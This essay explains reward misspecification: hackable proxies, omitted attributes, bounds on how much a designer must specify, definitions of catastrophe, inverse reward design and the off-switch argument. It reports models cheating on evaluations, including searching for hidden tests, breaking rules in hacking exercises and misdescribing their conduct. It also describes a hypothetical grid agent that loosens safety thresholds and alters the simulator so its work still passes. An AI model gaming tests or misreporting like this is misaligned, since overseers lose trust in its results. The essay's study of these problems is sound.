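In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the robot's reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean, the omission is harmless. A set with a higher reward includes at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for the kitchen if the robot doesn't clean it, so the set is never worse for the owner. If the reward also leaves out the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

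Even the harmless version fails once the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy earns a higher reward, 0.6 to 0.5, but its true score is 0.6 and the second's is 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose a proxy and a true measure never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same score. Then some policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. An agent can achieve any score in between by tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two. Suppose that on the true measure, some other policy scores the same as a coin with a 60% chance of choosing the best policy, but on the proxy it scores the same as a coin with a 40% chance. A coin with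 a 50% chance then scores lower than this policy on the true measure and higher on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore match the same coin on both measures, so the measures rank all policies identically.

A proxy that differs from the true measure only in scale, or by potential-based shaping, passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Any proxy that changes the ranking fails, unless it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. This remains true even if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a proxy that ranks them differently from the true measure and still passes.

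Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because some conceivable policy leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change, but a robot that washes the dishes instead is not a practical concern. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause trouble in practice. However, they also cite experiments in which training on a deliberately imperfect reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Other work they describe shows that the proxy and true scores can rise together until the true score suddenly collapses.

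### Leaving out one attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the result can get when a measure omits something. In the paper's model, the designer cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, but can include only some of them in the measure. The paper's example is a website that recommends content, where advertising revenue is easy to measure but the community's well-being is not, though both depend on the same space and attention.

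In a simple example with two attributes, the designer values the sum of revenue, *R*, and well-being, *W*. The site starts with *R* = 0 and *W* = 10, and the most well-being it can offer at revenue *R* is 10 − *R*²/4. The first few advertisements reduce well-being only slightly, while later ones reduce it more because they displace things readers value more.

| Revenue (the agent's score) | Well-being | Total (what the designer wants) |
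|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | −6 | 2 |
| 12 | −26 | −14 |

An agent that maximises revenue scores higher with each row of the table. The designer's total peaks at 11 and then falls for as long as well-being can fall. An agent that can raise revenue only to 2 produces the best possible result, and anyone who tested it would conclude that the measure works. A stronger agent with the same measure leaves the site worse off than it was with no agent.

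Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, since otherwise the agent could trade away a little more of it. But if well-being could never fall below 9, the agent would stop exactly where the designer wanted. Their main result requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds here because each unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the last. If each unit always reduced well-being by half a unit, the total would keep rising and the omission would do no harm.

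These conditions seem plausible for many things people want, since most goods matter less the more of them a person has. But the model is abstract, and the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions a concern about how far the results apply to real-world settings.

One remedy in the paper is to stop the agent from changing anything that the measure leaves out, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the example, this would prevent the site from earning anything, because it starts with no resources to spare. It is also hard in general to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other remedy is for people to watch the agent and revise the measure as they go. The site's owner could reward revenue until it reached 2 and then switch the agent off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such supervision can guarantee an improvement if the agent changes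 the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone intervened. Supervision also requires that people remain able to change the measure.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could try to avoid these problems by writing a much more detailed measure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, Marklund and colleagues ask how much detail would be enough. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes and gives the agent a proxy for them. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

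Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward rearranges the world and probably destroys most of what people value. They set a safety threshold between the value of having the first robot and that of having the second, and call anything below it catastrophic.

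Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ *D*/*a*.

Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance. If *a* is one in a million, a measure that identifies one good outcome is almost no help, because the agent probably can't reach it. The measure has to identify something like a million good outcomes so that the agent can reach one of them. *D* reflects how hard it is to identify a good outcome in the first place. With a safety threshold of *q*, and with ε for the value of optimising an unrelated reward (plus half a standard deviation),

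*D* = *q* log₂(*q*/ε) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − ε)).

Suppose *q* is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and *a* is one in a million. Then *D* is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is far larger, because an outcome for a coding agent is a complete record of future requests, data and test results. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the designer might need to supply millions or billions of terabytes. But for *D* to reach even one terabyte in this example, ε would have to be about one in two to the power of 16 trillion, so the theorem is alarming only if good outcomes are that rare.

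It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The independence assumption seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because people's preferences are highly structured. For example, the short instruction "avoid blackouts" rules out an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

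Short instructions have their own problems, as the example of an electricity grid shows. The operator rewards a coding agent for keeping outages rare and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The operator could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but a capable agent may have many others, and one could go unnoticed until it causes a serious blackout.

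The paper also has a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy will produce better results than the harmless robot if the agent optimises it only gently, however little information the designer can provide. Developers already do something like this when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its original version. The theorem doesn't specify how gently to optimise, though, and a weaker agent is also less useful. On the website, the right place to stop was a revenue of 2, but the owner could find it only by knowing how much each advertisement reduced well-being.

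### What counts as a catastrophe

The March definition depends on what a superintelligent agent with an unrelated goal would manage to do, which is hard to know. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy used a definition of this type in an early version of the March paper. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), they call it problematic and replace it with one that doesn't depend on any agent's abilities.

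The new definition also has two reference points. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a history that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, this is a random history that is independent of those preferences and that the shortest possible computer program can describe. An agent's performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

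*V* ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In a small example grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that averages 7 is harmful, but it has undone only about a tenth of the difference between them, while one that averages 3.9 has undone half.

They use the computer game Minecraft to explain why losing the whole difference would be a catastrophe. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. A program that filled the world with random blocks would destroy it. A malicious agent could do worse by building a city the player detests, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. Most researchers who worry about misaligned AI fear an agent that destroys the city while pursuing something else, so the worst possible outcome is the wrong standard for judging a catastrophe. So is the best possible outcome, because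 an agent can fall well short of it and still improve the city.

The definition works only when the baseline is better than the orthogonal value, and which history is simplest depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues argue only informally that any common language would give a catastrophic result in Minecraft. A more practical problem is that the definition uses averages. In the grid world, an agent with a 90% chance of scoring 10 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 averages 9, which is better than having no agent, so the definition doesn't count it as harmful even though it loses everything in one run out of ten. A designer who objects to that risk needs to score it separately.

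### Language models that exploit their tests

Documented cases so far are much milder than these catastrophes, but language models do exploit the tests that evaluators use to score them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents in early 2026 with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that require eight hours or more involved cheating. Some agents, for example, searched for hidden test cases.

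Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR measures the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a person. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks, the result was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR did not consider either figure robust. In OpenAI's tests on real coding tasks from its employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one of every 400 tasks.

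Britain's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in simulated hacking exercises with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules or took shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs without being prompted to. These rates are lower bounds because the institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable check, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

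The institute found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods had a substantial effect. Newer results are consistent with these findings. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a December 2026 benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Some other recent models had far higher rates, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

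Greater capability therefore gives a model more ways to exploit a measure, but doesn't by itself determine whether the model will use them. This limits how far the theorems apply, since they assume that the agent does whatever scores best. However, the benchmark has only 25 scenarios, and an agent in ordinary use may have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities a day would cheat between five and six times a week on average.

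### Treating the written measure as evidence

The theorem about bits applies to a measure that the designer fixes in advance. A designer can instead build an agent that treats the written measure as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt and grass. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered.

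A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight across the lava, since nothing in the reward reliably discourages it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot ask which true measures would have led Alice to write this reward, given the maps she had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(true measure | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true measure) × P(true measure).

The middle term is large when the written reward produces behaviour on Alice's maps that scores highly under the true measure. If Alice had wanted the robot to drive on grass, her reward would have been a poor choice, so the robot can almost rule that out. But her maps had no lava, so her reward would have worked equally well on them whether she hated lava, liked it or didn't care. The robot should therefore remain as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

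It still has to choose a route. Suppose each step costs one point, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight. Suppose also that the robot thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points:

| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |

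If the robot maximises the average, it crosses the lava, so being uncertain has made it no safer than being certain that lava was worth nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst measure it still considers plausible. It could then lose 14 points on the direct route, so it takes the detour.

In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even with only raw sensor readings and no signal that identified lava. The method also helped when two sensors had always matched in training but later differed on which squares were targets. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The method worked less well when software had already sorted the ground into Alice's original categories. Her reward then depended on the raw sensor readings in a more complicated way, which made it harder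 to infer what she might have wanted.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about such cases, which would make it more useful but requires someone to be available. Their simulations used small grids and simple linear rewards, and assumed that designers make independent mistakes, though a real designer may make the same mistake repeatedly.

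### Agents that don't know what people want

Stuart Russell has argued for making uncertainty of this kind a basic part of AI. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* explains that when a system in a laboratory has the wrong objective, its designers can reset it, correct the objective and try again. A system in the real world may do harm before they can correct it, and the more intelligent it is, the worse the harm will be. An agent that knows its objective may be wrong has a reason to let people correct it.

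An agent that is unsure whether a plan is good for its owner has a reason to let the owner switch it off. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to the owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average, and if the agent switches itself off, that is worth 0. If the agent instead proposes the plan and waits, and the owner knows which case is true, the owner will let the plan go ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 7 points on average. If the agent were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

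The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e* points, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below about 46%. An agent that wrongly believed its owner erred more often than that would act without permission. So the proposal requires the agent to have a good model of people, which is difficult to learn.

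*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who judge a situation partly by what it will lead to, while the method that learns from their judgments assumes they judge it for its own sake. For instance, a fleet owner comparing short clips of a taxi may prefer one that ends at a charging station, because a charged taxi can carry passengers later. The agent may learn that being at a charging station is good in itself and never leave. The paper proves, for a simple example, that even slight confusion of this kind can cause severe misalignment.

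A supporter of Russell's approach could reply that the agent should also be uncertain about its model of people, and keep learning from their corrections. That would help with the taxi, whose owner would soon notice that it never left the charger. It helps less if people notice the mistake only after serious harm, or if the agent is confident that their corrections are wrong.

People may also have inconsistent preferences. If an owner's answers form a cycle, the agent can treat one of them as a slip and ask again, which works if the owner would correct it after some thought. If not, there is no consistent measure to discover. A capable agent whose job was to satisfy preferences could also do well by encouraging people to want things that are easy to provide. Its designer would have to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable, and uncertainty alone doesn't settle which are.

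Another objection is that someone has to choose the prior, meaning the probabilities that the agent gives to different measures before it has any evidence. Marklund and colleagues similarly observe that the designer chooses the agent's prior, so evaluators should treat it as part of what they are testing. But a prior usually commits the designer to less than a fixed measure does. Suppose the agent starts by giving the correct measure a probability of only 1%, and each answer from its owner is four times as likely under that measure as under the alternatives. After five such answers, the probability is about 91%. If the designer had fixed a different measure, the correct one would have started with a probability of zero, and no number of answers would have raised it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't perform well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation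 to the true reward.

### When designers want different things

All of these replies depend on the agent having something to find out. An agent that is uncertain about its objective can ask Alice about lava, and her answer settles the matter. But the three taxi designers priced a serious injury differently, at $1 million, $5 million and $15 million. An agent could question them until it knew each price exactly, and it would still have to choose between policies A, B and C.

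Its programmers might treat the disagreement as uncertainty by giving each price a one-in-three chance of being correct. The agent would then act on the mean price of $7 million and choose B. If the programmers instead gave the highest price a 90% chance and the others 5% each, the mean would be $13.8 million and the agent would choose A. These probabilities set how much each designer's price counts, rather than expressing beliefs about which price is correct. Asking the designers more questions can't show which weights are right, because each designer's answers only confirm that designer's own price.

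Planning for the worst case doesn't avoid the choice either. Every policy costs most at the highest price, so an agent as cautious as the robot near the lava would choose A, acting on the preference of the designer who wanted $15 million. The fleet's operator has to choose a rule for combining the designers' preferences before telling the agent whose preferences to learn.
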